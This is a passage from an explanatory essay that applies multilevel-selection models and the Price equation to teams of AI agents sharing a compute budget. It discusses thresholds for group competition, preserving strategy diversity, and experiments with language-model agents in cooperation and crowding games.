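Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested whether language models respond similarly. Six copies of one model played the repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Under the rules in the prompt, players got three points each if both cooperated and one each if both defected. If only one defected, it got five points and the other got none. The prompt used the names "action_a" and "action_b" for the moves to avoid hints.

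In one version of the tournament, each agent played all the others and tried to get the highest personal score. In another, the researchers formed two teams of three, and agents played only against the other team and tried to get the highest team score. In the combined version, the agents were also in teams, but they played everyone and pursued both goals. The researchers ran each version five times with each of three small open models. The table gives the average share of cooperative moves.

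| Model | Personal goal, all opponents | Team goal, rivals only | Both goals, all opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most in the combined version, mainly because they cooperated more with teammates. They also cooperated more often in the first round, when they did not know who their opponent was. Cogito cooperated most when it played only rivals, but it also did worst on questions about the game, and Tonini and Galke suspect it understood less of what was happening.

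Tonini and Galke attribute the increase to pressure from the other team, but the prompts suggest a simpler explanation. Two teammates who cooperate add six points to their team's total, compared with five if one defects and two if both do. An agent that wants a high team score should therefore cooperate with a teammate whether or not there is a rival. Against the other team, defecting always earns more points. Each agent had two teammates among its five opponents in the combined version and none in the team-only version. The goal and the mix of opponents changed along with the rivalry, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. A version with a team score but no opposing team would help separate them.

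Either way, selection played no part, because nobody copied the successful agents or closed the losing team. If agents became more restrained in such a setting, the change would belong to the transmission term, because the same agents would be behaving differently. Editing the prompt could also undo the change.

Groups can also affect a shared resource by changing when agents try to use it. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents built on very small language models compete for limited capacity. In each round, an agent either tried to use the resource or held back. Johnson then added a mechanism that grouped agents with similar tendencies, which usually produced two opposing groups of three and one agent on its own. When there was room for only two agents, this reduced the overload rate by about 12 percentage points, because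 fewer agents tried to use the resource at once. When capacity was ample, it made overloads slightly more common. No agent left copies here either, so a drop in overload after an operator introduces teams is not by itself evidence of selection between teams.

### Splitting a compute budget

None of these studies divided a compute budget among teams of AI agents and copied the successful teams. The advice below is therefore inferred from the algebra and from models of other populations.

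Each team should have its own limit, so that overuse harms the team responsible for it. Separate limits on paper are not enough if teams still share something else that runs short, such as a cluster of processors or an account with one provider. Suppose that a fraction *g* of each agent's copies depends on its draw from a common pool, and the rest on the fitness rule for separate teams. In copies per agent, total selection for restraint in the two-team example is then

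0.105(1 − *g*) − 0.25*g*

This turns negative when *g* exceeds about 0.30. Under these assumptions, restraint would begin to decline only once teams shared almost a third of what determines their growth.

The number of agents in each team should then depend on what the team achieves, not on how much it uses. Organisations often base next year's budget on this year's use. If an operator did this with the two teams, Team B would receive 60% of the budget because its agents had drawn 18 of the 30 units. If the operator also copied agents within each team in proportion to their use, the share of restrained agents would fall to 33.3%, as in the common pool, even though each team had its own account.

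An operator may have good reason to keep some teams at a fixed size, for example if each serves a different customer. The operator could still let other teams grow or shrink according to their results, or fill vacancies elsewhere with surplus copies from productive teams, as long as such transfers are rare enough to keep the teams different.

Telling teams that they are competing is easier than reorganising budgets and may work immediately. But it could make matters worse if the teams draw on the same pool, because an agent told to beat another team has a reason to take more from it. Phi-4 cooperated least, in 13% of moves, when it played for its team only against rivals. An operator should check total use before and after adding such a prompt.

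## How strong selection between groups must be in the long run

The gain for restraint in the two-team example does not last. If both teams stay together and keep growing by the same rule, the restrained share of the population peaks at 65.7% after four steps. It is below half by the eleventh step and below 10% by the twenty-first. By then almost every agent descends from Team A, so differences between teams can no longer offset the decline of restraint within Team A.

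Restraint lasts only if copies of teams that are still restrained keep replacing teams that have decayed. How fast they must do so depends on how quickly exploitative agents spread within a team and how many nearly restrained teams there are at the start.

### A model with two kinds of copying

*Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups* (Cooney, Levin and colleagues, 2022) brings together a family of models in which both agents and groups leave copies. An agent's copy replaces a random member of the same group. A group's copy has the same mix of agents and replaces another group chosen at random. Agents with higher payoffs leave copies more often, and so do groups with higher average payoffs. An operator copies a group by closing one team and duplicating another with every member's settings intact.

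If there are very many groups and each is very large, chance averages out, and we only need to know how common each mix of agents is. Let *p* be the restrained share of a group and *f*(*p*) the density of groups with that share, like a histogram with very narrow bars. Let π_C and π_D be the payoffs of restrained and exploitative agents (the letters stand for "cooperate" and "defect"), and *G*(*p*) the average payoff in a group. Then

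∂*f*/∂*t* = ∂/∂*p* [*p*(1 − *p*)(π_D − π_C) *f*] + λ*f* [*G*(*p*) − average *G*]

where the average is over all groups.

The first term describes selection within groups, which changes the mix of agents inside each group but not the number of groups. Each group follows the replicator equation, so its share of restrained agents falls.

The second term describes competition between groups, which changes how many groups have each mix but not the mix inside any group. Groups with above-average payoffs become more common and the rest become rarer.

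*Long-Time Behavior of a PDE Replicator Equation for Multilevel Selection* (Cooney and Mori, 2022) defines λ, the strength of competition between groups relative to selection within them, as Λ*w*_G/*w*_I. Here Λ is how often groups are copied relative to agents, *w*_G is how strongly payoffs affect the copying of groups, and *w*_I is how strongly they affect the copying of agents. An operator can therefore raise λ by reviewing teams more often, giving results more weight in those reviews, or giving results less weight when copying individual agents.

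Multiplying the equation by *p* and adding up over all groups gives the change in the restrained share of the population:

d(average *p*)/d*t* = λCov(*G*, *p*) − average of *p*(1 − *p*)(π_D − π_C)

These are the between-group and within-group terms of the Price equation, with the first multiplied by λ. In the two-team example, λ was 1 because each team grew by exactly the number of copies its members left.

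### The threshold

In the long run, the outcome depends only on groups that start with almost all their agents restrained. In the example, an exploitative agent in such a group has a payoff advantage of 0.3, so the share of exploitative agents grows in proportion to e^(0.3*t*) while they are rare. A group that is still mostly restrained after a long time *t* must have started with an exploitative share smaller than about e^(−0.3*t*).

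A number called θ measures how scarce groups with almost no exploitative agents are at the start. For small ε, the fraction of groups that start with an exploitative share below ε is roughly proportional to ε^θ. If every mix is equally common at the start, θ is 1, and one group in ten has fewer than 10% exploitative agents. In the simplest starting distribution with θ = 4, only one in 10,000 does.

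The fraction of groups that can still be mostly restrained at time *t* thus shrinks in proportion to e^(−0.3θ*t*). Meanwhile, these groups multiply. A fully restrained group has a payoff 1.7 higher than a fully exploitative one, so competition between groups increases their number, relative to exploitative groups, in proportion to e^(1.7λ*t*). Restraint survives if the second rate is larger than the first. In general, λ must exceed

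λ* = θ[π_D(1) − π_C(1)] / [*G*(1) − *G*(0)]

The numerator contains the advantage of being exploitative in an otherwise restrained group, and the denominator is the advantage of a fully restrained group over a fully exploitative one. Cooney and Mori proved that such a threshold exists for any smooth payoff functions, as long as exploitative agents do better than restrained ones at every mix of the two, and fully restrained groups do better than fully exploitative ones.

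With *b* = 2 and *c* = 0.3, λ* is 0.3/1.7, or 0.18, if θ = 1, and 0.71 if θ = 4. Suppose an operator copies agents about once a day, and payoffs affect the copying of agents and teams equally strongly. With θ = 1, the operator would have to copy teams at least about every five days. If the operator copied teams monthly, λ would be about 0.03, and exploitation would take over.

Restraint disappeared in the two-team example, even though λ was 1, because no team started out more than 80% restrained, which makes θ effectively infinite. If some teams start with no exploitative agents, θ is zero, and in this model any competition between teams is enough to keep restraint from disappearing.

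Above the threshold, the average payoff approaches

*G*(1) − (θ/λ)[π_D(1) − π_C(1)]

With λ = 0.5 and θ = 1, this is 1.7 − 0.6 = 1.1 out of a possible 1.7, measured from the payoff of a fully exploitative team. About 65% of agents are then restrained. Solving the equation for these values shows that the teams remain very different from one another. In 18% of teams, more than 90% of agents are restrained, while in 28%, most agents are exploitative. The overall distribution stays the same only because copies of teams that have not yet decayed keep replacing teams that have. Assortment (*F*) settles at 0.26, and the two terms of the Price equation cancel.

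The threshold also depends on how much payoff agents give up through restraint. Cooney and colleagues studied a game in which cooperators can make different amounts of effort and defectors make none. In one of their examples, a group does best when everyone makes an effort of 5, which gives each member a payoff of 25. If λ and θ are both 1, cooperators who make that effort die out, because λ equals the threshold and has to be above it. An effort of 2.5 gives each member only 18.75 when everyone makes it, but cooperators who make it can survive, and the long-run average payoff is 12.5. An operator who reviews teams infrequently may therefore get better results from a moderate limit on calls than from a strict one.

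### The shadow of lower-level selection

When fully restrained groups do best, strong enough competition between groups brings the population as close to the best outcome as we like. But a mixed group may do better than a fully restrained one. For example, restrained agents might leave part of their team's call limit unused, so a few heavier users would raise the team's total.

Cooney and colleagues represent this with a *synergy* parameter *d*, which changes the payoff when two restrained agents interact. Average payoff becomes (*b* − *c*)*p* + *dp*². If *d* is sufficiently negative, it is highest at

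*p* = −(*b* − *c*)/(2*d*)

The paper prints this formula without the minus sign, which would make the best share negative. With *b* = 2, *c* = 0.3 and *d* = −1.2, the best mix is 71% restrained, with a payoff of 0.60, compared with 0.50 for a fully restrained group.

The long-run average payoff can never exceed 0.50, however large λ is, so even very strong competition between groups does not fill the population with groups that are 71% restrained. Cooney and colleagues call this the *shadow of lower-level selection*.

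The reason is that a mixed group cannot stay mixed. A group at the best mix produces many copies, but exploitative agents spread in all of them, and eventually every copy is more exploitative than the best mix. New groups at that mix can come only from groups that were more restrained before. These ultimately descend from groups so close to fully restrained that they take a very long time to decay, and during that time they multiply at the rate of a fully restrained group. The whole population therefore cannot grow faster than that rate in the long run.

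By the same reasoning, when λ is very large, groups are most numerous at the point where 42% of their agents are restrained. Groups that decay from near full restraint multiply faster than average until they reach that point, because their payoff stays above 0.50 until then. The population therefore ends up with far fewer restrained agents than the best mix. Most agents are exploitative, and the payoff is the same as if all of them were restrained.

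With the synergy, competition between groups must also be much stronger. For θ = 1, λ* is 3, compared with 0.18 without the synergy, because an exploitative agent in an otherwise restrained group now has an advantage of 1.5, and a fully restrained group is only 0.5 better than a fully exploitative one.

Reciprocity lowers the threshold but not the ceiling. In another model by Cooney and colleagues, cooperators recognise a defector with a certain probability and refuse to help it. If that probability is 10%, the threshold in the example without synergy falls from 0.18 to 0.06. The payoff of a fully restrained group sets the ceiling, and reciprocity doesn't change that payoff because the group has no defectors to refuse.

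An operator who knew the best mix could avoid the shadow by filling vacancies by quota, keeping 71% of the agents in every team restrained. The quota, rather than selection, would then maintain the mix.

### When chance decides

In a finite population where every copy is exact, one type eventually takes over by chance. The long-run question is therefore which type is more likely to take over.

Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak gave a simple answer in 2006. In their model, agents' copies stay in the same group until the group reaches its maximum size, *n*. It then sometimes splits in two, and another group disappears, which keeps the number of groups at *m* (in the earlier sections, *m* was the share of copies that move between teams). If selection is weak, splitting is rare, and *n* and *m* are large, selection favours restraint when

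*b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m*

Many small groups are therefore better for restraint than a few large ones. In the example, *b*/*c* is about 6.7, so the condition holds if the number of agents per team, *n*, is less than about 5.7 times the number of teams, *m*. With a hundred agents per team, an operator would need at least 18 teams to meet the condition.

"Favours" has a weak meaning here, because selection can favour restraint even when a new restrained agent nearly always fails to take over. Cooney and colleagues analyse a similar model, in which each group becomes uniform before groups compete. Suppose that model has twenty teams of ten, and each extra unit of payoff makes an agent or a team about 10% more likely to leave a copy. A lone restrained agent among 199 exploitative ones then takes over the population about 1.4% of the time, compared with 0.5% for an agent with no advantage or disadvantage.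 A lone exploitative agent among 199 restrained ones takes over about 0.07% of the time.

When teams are rarely copied, restraint dies out in the model with very large groups but can survive in these finite ones, because chance can make a small group fully restrained. With selection as weak as in the last example, a team of ten that starts with half its agents restrained becomes entirely restrained 46% of the time, and its restraint cannot decay after that. For a team of a thousand, the probability of becoming entirely restrained is about three in ten million.

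Results for small populations can also change with the strength of selection. In the collective-risk experiment, Huynh and colleagues found that the same language models won when selection was stronger, but not when it was weak. Traulsen and Nowak's rule assumes weak selection, so it may not apply when an operator always copies the best team.

### Where AI agents differ from the model

The assumption that groups reproduce without changing their mix of members suits AI agents better than animals. An operator can duplicate a whole team exactly, whereas a herd or a tribe usually splits or sends out a few founders.

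The assumption that copies are exact is much less safe. In the market experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, every agent, including the twenty founders, had a rewritten prompt. In the model with very large groups, if a small but steady share of restrained agents' copies are exploitative, no group can stay close to fully restrained. All groups then decay towards the same mix, which is mostly exploitative if such errors are rare. Raising λ does not help, because copying groups cannot bring back a mix that no group still has. In real teams, chance would keep creating some differences between groups, so restraint might still survive, but the formula for λ* would not predict when.

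Copying between groups has a similar effect, since a restrained team can import an exploitative prompt. Traulsen and Nowak extended their rule to include migration. The required *b*/*c* rises by one for each migrant that a group sends out, on average, during its lifetime. In the experiment by Willis and colleagues, users copied one another across groups and no group existed long enough to leave a copy, so the threshold does not apply.

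A company may also have too few teams for the λ* equation, which assumes so many groups that even the rarest starting mixes are present. With ten teams, θ has no clear meaning.

Unlike nature, operators can save the settings of a fully restrained team and use them to start new teams when the running ones have lost their restraint. This restores the source of restrained teams that the model depends on, whatever errors have built up, as long as the saved version still works with current tools and AI models.

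### Groups that compete in pairs

In the models so far, a group's chance of leaving a copy depends on its own payoff, and the copy can replace any other group. Operators often compare two versions directly instead and keep the better one. Alexiou and Cooney (2024), in *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection*, study this case. Groups meet in random pairs, and a copy of the winner replaces the loser. They conjecture that the threshold is

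λ* = θ[π_D(1) − π_C(1)] / [ρ(1,0) − ρ(0,1)]

where ρ(1,0) is the probability that a fully restrained group beats a fully exploitative one, and ρ(0,1) is the probability that it loses. Here λ depends on how often groups meet, and the win probabilities reflect how much payoffs matter. Alexiou and Cooney proved that exploitation takes over if λ is low enough. The exact threshold agrees well with their simulations, but they did not prove it.

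If a fully restrained team wins 85% of the time, λ* in the example is 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43 for θ = 1. If it always wins, λ* is still 0.30. A larger benefit from restraint helps only by making victory more likely, so once victory is certain, the operator can only compare teams more often or reduce the advantage of exploitation inside teams.

The shadow of lower-level selection appears here too. In the limit of very strong competition between groups, the surviving groups have exactly even odds against a fully restrained group, even if some mixed groups could beat it.

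The outcome also depends on which groups compete with each other. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2020) point out in *The cancellation effect at the group level* that earlier group-selection models generally let every group compete equally with every other. Cooney and colleagues report that Akdeniz and van Veelen found restraint has worse odds when groups arranged in a circle compete only with their neighbours. A successful group then mostly displaces groups like itself, which is the group-level version of Taylor's result about helping neighbours who are also competitors.

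Local competition can have the opposite effect if groups exploit one another. Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models*, simulated a ring of 1,000 groups with about a hundred members each. A group's payoff rose with its neighbours' cooperation and fell with its own, so selection worked against cooperation both within and between groups. Groups reproduced by splitting randomly in two, which made the daughter groups differ. The model also included small mutations.

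Ispolatov and colleagues simulated groups arranged in a ring. In one version, the groups with the highest payoffs on the whole ring were the most likely to split, and one half replaced a randomly chosen neighbour. Cooperation died out, even without selection within groups. It survived over a range of conditions when the new half replaced the neighbour with the lower payoff instead. It also survived when a group disappeared and half of its more successful neighbour took its place. Selection between neighbours was essential in these simulations, while selection across the whole ring was optional and sometimes reduced cooperation. On a square grid with a larger benefit from cooperation, the average level of cooperation was 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it fell to 0.51 when the strength of selection within groups was doubled.

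Teams that draw on one common pool are in a similar position, because a restrained team leaves more for the others. But if the pool is equally open to every team, there are no neighbourhoods, and restraint disappears in the model, as it does with the common pool in the two-team example.

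## Whether saving restraint also saves diversity

The Price equation tracks the average of a trait. If selection between teams completely overcomes selection within them, the average reaches 1 and every agent is restrained, which is still a monoculture. The local-resource simulation by Zandee and his colleagues came close to this, with restraint so common that selection had little variation left to act on.

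The fitness rule in the two-team example does not keep both strategies in the population, because the condition for restraint to spread is the same however common restraint already is. If an operator keeps drawing random teams of four, restraint spreads through the population until every agent is restrained, whereas with teams of ten it declines until every agent is exploitative.

### When selection adds diversity

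With two types, diversity is 2*p*(1 − *p*), the chance that two agents drawn at random differ. If the restrained share changes by Δ*p*, then

change in diversity = 2(*p* + Δ*p*)(1 − *p* − Δ*p*) − 2*p*(1 − *p*) = 2[(1 − 2*p*)Δ*p* − (Δ*p*)²]

The term with (1 − 2*p*) is positive when the rarer type gains. The squared term always lowers diversity, but it is small unless the step is large.

In the two-team example, the types start out equally common, so only the squared part of the change in diversity is left. The restrained share rises by 5.7 points, and diversity falls from 0.500 to 0.494. The same rise would have increased diversity from 0.32 to 0.38 if the restrained share had started at 20%, and reduced it from 0.32 to 0.25 if the share had started at 80%.

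Selection for restraint therefore adds diversity only while restrained agents are a minority, and only if their share doesn't grow too much in one step. Their new share must be smaller than the old share of exploitative agents.

In ecology, selection can also change which species is most common without changing diversity. Godsoe, Eisen and colleagues (2020), in *Selection and Biodiversity Change*, imagine a community with one moose for every two squirrels that later has two moose for every squirrel. Selection has strongly favoured moose, but diversity is 4/9 both before and after because the two species have swapped proportions.

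Godsoe and his co-authors apply the Price equation to diversity by treating rarity as the trait. For the measure used here, an agent's rarity is the share of the population that differs from it, which is 1 − *p* for a restrained agent and *p* for an exploitative one. Diversity is the average rarity, so the equation splits its change into two terms:

selection on rarity = (1 − 2*p*)Δ*p*

change in rarity = (1 − 2*p*)Δ*p* − 2(Δ*p*)²

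For the moose and squirrels, selection on rarity is +1/9, because the rarer species left more descendants. The change in rarity is −1/9, because those descendants were no longer rare. This second term replaces the transmission term and can be large even if every agent leaves exact copies, since an agent's rarity depends on the rest of the population.

To tell whether selection is preserving diversity, an operator therefore needs to check whether agents with rare strategies leave more copies than agents with common ones, not just whether restrained agents are becoming more common.

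### Diversity within teams and between them

The variance of the trait in the two-team example is 0.25, of which 0.16 lies within the teams and 0.09 between them. Diversity, the probability that two randomly chosen agents differ, is twice the variance, or 0.50. Two agents from the same team differ with a probability of 0.32, and the difference between the teams adds the remaining 0.18.

If all ten restrained agents are in Team A and all ten exploitative agents are in Team B, total diversity is still 0.50, all of it between the teams. The population is as diverse as one with two types can be, but each team contains only one type, so an operator who looked only inside teams would conclude that diversity had disappeared.

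This arrangement favors restraint the most, because exploitative agents have no restrained teammates to take advantage of, but it also preserves the least diversity. Each restrained agent in Team A leaves 2.7 copies and each exploitative agent in Team B leaves 1, so the restrained share rises to 73% after one step, 88% after two and 95% after three. Diversity falls to 0.39, 0.21 and 0.09. With the original mixed teams, diversity was still 0.494 after the first step.

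Fixed quotas would preserve the difference between two uniform teams, but restraint would still decline in any mixed team. An operator could guarantee places for a few very different teams and let the others compete.

Giving teams different work may not be enough to keep them different. *Rapid Shifts in Relative Abundance Obscure Temporal Diversity Changes in a Metacommunity* (Godsoe, Allen and colleagues, 2025) splits changes in diversity among plant-eating insects into selection at several levels. The insects lived in enclosures with different combinations of host plants, which were meant to produce distinct communities. Selection between the plant treatments had a negligible effect on diversity, while rapid rises and falls in the numbers of a few aphid species across the whole experiment had a much larger one. Similarly, the spread of a prompt that does well everywhere could outweigh the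 effect of giving teams of agents different customers.

For splits like this, Godsoe and his co-authors recommend Shannon entropy, the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify an individual's type. They warn that other indices can make diversity within groups look larger than diversity in the whole population. That cannot happen with the variance split used here, as long as each team is weighted by its size, because the part between teams is itself a variance and cannot be negative. The proportions still depend on the measure. In the two-team example, 64% of diversity lies within teams by variance and 72% by Shannon entropy.

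### More than two strategies

Some measures of diversity are not averages, so the ordinary Price equation cannot split them. A widely used one is the *effective number* of strategies, the number of equally common strategies that would give the same diversity. For the measure used here, it is 1 divided by (1 − diversity). A population split evenly between two types has an effective number of 2, and one that is 90% restrained has an effective number of 1.22.

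Frank and Godsoe (2020), in *The generalized Price equation*, extend the split to any statistic that depends on the frequencies of types and a measurement for each type. They first change the frequencies while holding the measurements at their old values, then update the measurements. Each step gives one term, and the two terms add up to the whole change. In the two-team example, the effective number falls from 2 to 1.97, entirely from updating the measurements, because both types were equally rare at the start. Frank and Godsoe also show how to expand the calculation for groups inside groups.

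An average can also stay the same while the mix of strategies changes. Suppose half the agents are exploitative, a quarter hold back by sending fewer calls, and a quarter hold back by waiting longer after a refusal. If the agents that wait longer replace all those that send fewer calls, the restrained share is still 50%, so the ordinary Price equation shows no change. But the chance that two random agents follow different strategies falls from 0.625 to 0.5.

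The philosopher of biology Stephen Mann gives a version of the equation for such cases in *The Price Equation Since Price* (2025). He represents each type as a list of zeros with a single 1 in its own position, so the population average is a list of the types' shares. The derivation then works as before. In the example, the share of exploitative agents would not change, the share that send fewer calls would fall by 25 percentage points, and the share that wait longer would rise by 25. The change can still be split into selection between and within groups, with one figure per strategy in each term.

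Mann points out that we can also use the ordinary Price equation to detect a loss of variety in a numerical trait, by taking the squared distance from the average as the trait. Suppose agents send between ten and twenty calls each, and an operator shuts down those that send the fewest and the most. The average may stay at fifteen while the range narrows, and the covariance between fitness and squared distance would be negative.

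### What protects a mixture

Two competing strategies coexist if each can increase when it is rare and the other has settled at its normal level. *Permanence via invasion graphs* traces this test, known as *mutual invasibility*, to work by MacArthur, Levins and later ecologists. A strategy that fails the test is in danger even if it is common now. *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* explains that such a species declines to extinction once it becomes scarce for any reason.

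In the two-team example, restraint fails the test within each team, because an exploitative agent leaves 0.3 more copies than a restrained one, whatever the mix of the two types. When the search service charges a fee per call, both types pass the test, so a mixture survives without any groups.

A similar mixture can arise naturally in yeast. Most strains release the enzyme invertase, which breaks table sugar down into simpler sugars that the cells prefer. About 99% of the simpler sugar drifts away to other cells, according to *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, so cells that make no enzyme can live off those that do. When Gore and others grew both kinds together, the population usually settled at a stable mixture.

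The 1% of the sugar that a producer keeps can explain this. When producers are rare, sugar is so scarce that even this small share outweighs the burden of making the enzyme. Once producers are common, there is plenty of sugar, and a cell does better by not making the enzyme. For agents, the equivalent would be work that helps the whole team but helps the agent that does it slightly more, such as keeping a shared store of search results up to date.

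Such a mixture may be bad for the group. *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters* describes fungus cultures with low relatedness in which social and cheating types still coexisted after 31 transfers to fresh medium. Ten transfers later, all but one of the lines still had both types. Their yields were between those of the two pure types, so the mixture produced less than the better type would have produced alone.

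A stable mixture can also disappear if agents can change by degrees. In the snowdrift game, which biologists often use to model coexistence like the yeast's, players either cooperate or cheat. Sasaki and Okada (2015), in *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game*, found that when players could choose any level of cooperation, the two types often merged into one. Assistants that can send any number of calls might likewise converge on fifteen.

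Selection between groups can also preserve a mixture of restrained and exploitative agents if mixed groups do best. Suppose an operator draws new random teams of four each period. An exploitative agent leaves 1 + 4*p* − 2.5*p*² copies, where *p* is the restrained share of its team, and a restrained agent leaves 0.3 fewer. Teams with three restrained agents and one exploitative agent leave the most copies.

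If nearly everyone is exploitative, a lone restrained agent improves its team so much that it leaves 1.54 copies, compared with one for agents in fully exploitative teams. If nearly everyone is restrained, a lone exploitative agent leaves 2.59 copies, compared with 2.2 for agents in fully restrained teams. Each type therefore spreads when rare, and the mixture settles at 58% restrained, with a diversity of 0.49. Restrained agents still do worse than their exploitative teammates in every mixed team, but at 58% the between-group term exactly offsets that loss.

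This example also shows that coexistence depends on a type's fitness relative to the other type's. *Negative frequency dependent selection unites ecology and evolution* gives two conditions for coexistence. Each type must have higher fitness when it is less common, and the ratio of its fitness to the other type's must fall as it becomes more common. The restrained agents meet only the second condition. They leave fewer copies when rare than when common, but when they are rare, the exploitative agents leave even fewer.

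Although the mixture is protected, selection does not produce the mix that would be best for groups, as with the shadow of lower-level selection. At 58% restrained, the average agent leaves 2.15 copies, slightly fewer than the 2.2 in a restrained monoculture and well below the 2.37 it would leave if every team had exactly three restrained members.

Yeast may also do best with a mix of cooperators and cheats. MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, challenge the assumption that universal cooperation is best for everyone. Meadows (2010) summarises the work in *The Upside of Slackers* and reports that a mix of enzyme producers and cheats gave the biggest yield. About a tenth of yeast strains are cheats.

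Finally, a mixture can survive because selection between groups favors restraint while selection within them favors exploitation. In the example without synergy, the model with very many large groups gives a long-run restrained share of 1 − 0.18/λ if every starting mix is equally common. Here λ is the relative strength of competition between groups, and 0.18 is its threshold. The table shows how diversity depends on λ.

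| Strength of competition between groups (λ) | Restrained share | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 or less | 0% | 0 |
| 0.35 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.46 |
| 1 | 82% | 0.29 |
| 5 | 96% | 0.07 |

Diversity peaks when competition between groups is twice as strong as the threshold. Beyond that point, if an operator reviews teams more often, restraint increases but diversity falls.

### A simulation with two ways to gather resources

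Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven (2026), in *Role Differentiation in a Coupled Resource Ecology under Multi-Level Selection*, tested whether selection on groups could maintain two ways of living. Their agents are simulated discs that move around a plane, controlled by small neural networks, and are much simpler than language-model agents.

A disc can *graze*, which means moving more slowly than the average disc and gaining resources in proportion to the difference. It can also *exchange*, which means that when two discs overlap, resources flow from the richer one to the poorer one. Grazing brings new resources into the group, exchange only redistributes them, and movement uses them up.

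Selection among individuals uses thresholds instead of ranking. A disc that keeps its store above 20 units for 40 time steps produces an offspring and gives it half the store. A disc that stays below 2 units for 40 steps dies. Discs also die at random from old age, but five in each group are immortal so that the group cannot die out.

An offspring inherits its parent's network connections after a *mutation operator* changes them. This operator is a second small network that takes into account the parent's recent activity and resources. All discs in a group share the same mutation operator and the rest of the controller, and selection between groups acts on these shared parts. Over 2,000 generations, the researchers compared 50 groups at a time from two starting conditions. They scored each group by the resources it grazed, minus those it used up, with a small bonus for longer lives. An optimisation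 algorithm then used the best groups to generate the next set of shared parts.

Exchange did not count towards a group's score, because it adds nothing to the total, but discs still gained more and more through it over the generations. Chaturvedi and colleagues then ran an optimised group for 30,000 steps with room for up to 250 discs, and classified each disc by whether its recent grazing gains, exchange gains or losses were largest. Both grazing and exchange stayed in use. Individual discs switched between them during their lives, while the proportions in the group became roughly stable.

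The researchers also tested which parts of the system mattered. Replacing the learned mutation operator with random noise made groups gather slightly less until the population levelled off. When the controller was also random, groups gathered almost nothing and hardly exchanged, so most of the benefit came from the shared controller.

Some of the diversity was built into the rules, because each way of living depends on other discs doing something else. Only discs that are slower than average can graze, so a group of equally slow discs would gain nothing from grazing. A group also cannot live on exchange alone, because some discs have to bring resources in. Grazing depends only on relative speed, so there is no stock to run down, and the simulation does not test whether different roles protect a pool from overuse.

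Survival thresholds could help preserve diversity because a strategy only has to be good enough to pass. If two strategies both pass and leave the same number of copies, the covariance between strategy and fitness is zero. In the language-model market, however, only the top earners supplied new prompts, and most populations that paid per token ended up with a single founding lineage. Chaturvedi and his co-authors did not run a version with ranking, so their experiment cannot show how much the thresholds contributed to diversity. The thresholds also favored some strategies over others, since a disc that refilled its store faster could reproduce more often.

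The kind of diversity also differs from that measured by 2*p*(1 − *p*), which counts inherited strategies. A disc that grazes early in its life and exchanges later has one inherited controller but two roles. Agents with identical prompts could likewise divide their work among several roles if each is instructed to do whatever the others are neglecting. That would keep the roles filled but would not protect the population from a mistake in the prompt.

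### Whether diversity helps the pool

Differences between agents are valuable when a pool has room for only some of them at once. Agents that reason alike may all try to use it at the same moment and then all stay away. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, tested this with the Minority Game, in which players repeatedly choose one of two sides. Players on the less crowded side score +1, and the others score −1.

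Eleven agents played 100 rounds, and the researchers analysed the last 50. Some agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. All had the same prompt and could see which side had won the previous three rounds.

| Agents running Pro | Pro's average score | Flash-Lite's average score | Pro's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 11 | −0.13 | −0.25 | +0.11 |
| 2 of 11 | −0.26 | −0.24 | −0.02 |
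| 3 of 11 | −0.27 | −0.24 | −0.04 |
| 6 of 11 | −0.46 | −0.13 | −0.33 |

The larger model did best when it was rare and worst when it was common. Chong and colleagues explain this with a model in which Flash-Lite agents lean slightly towards a predictable side and Pro agents choose the opposite side more reliably. Let ε be how far above one half the probability is that a Flash-Lite agent chooses its preferred side, and *q* the probability that a Pro agent opposes it. The advantage of the larger model should then disappear when its share reaches

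2ε / (2ε + 2*q* − 1)

They estimated ε as 0.039 and *q* as 0.737, which gives a share of 0.14. The measured advantage disappeared at about 0.13. Beyond that share, so many Pro agents make the same choice that it becomes the crowded one.

Agents did not reproduce in this game, but the results suggest that if operators had copied models according to their scores, a few Pro agents would have coexisted with many Flash-Lite agents. The evidence that Pro does worse when common is stronger than the evidence that it does better when rare. Pro's advantage when rare was 0.11 over three runs, with a standard error of 0.13. There were only two runs with six Pro agents, but Pro did worse in both.

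The most diverse population, with six Pro agents, did worse than a Flash-Lite monoculture. Averaged over all eleven agents, the loss per round was 0.26 with no Pro agents, 0.24 with one, 0.31 with six and 0.40 with eleven. Flash-Lite agents chose almost independently of one another, whereas Pro agents tended to choose together, so replacing Flash-Lite agents with Pro agents increased the number choosing together.

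Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, make the same distinction between sharing a strategy and acting together. Identical agents are harmless if each flips its own coin at the right rate, but they cause overloads when they draw the same conclusion from the same history. In 43 runs with three or four agents and room for one or two, overloads occurred in 72.5% of rounds with larger models, such as GPT-4-turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in 53.8% with smaller ones. Independent coin flips would have overloaded the resource about 26% of the time with three agents and one place, and 31% with four agents and two places. The comparison between model sizes is weak because other settings varied between runs.

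Johnson's experiment with seven very small language models, described earlier, compared populations of increasing complexity. The mixed populations used six models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with 124 to 410 million parameters. Each model predicted how many agents would try to use the resource next, and the agent used this forecast to set its own probability of trying. Some agents tended to act on the forecast and others to do the opposite. In the versions with learning, agents could adjust that tendency. Johnson ran each mixed population for 500 rounds with 20 random seeds at every capacity from one to six places.

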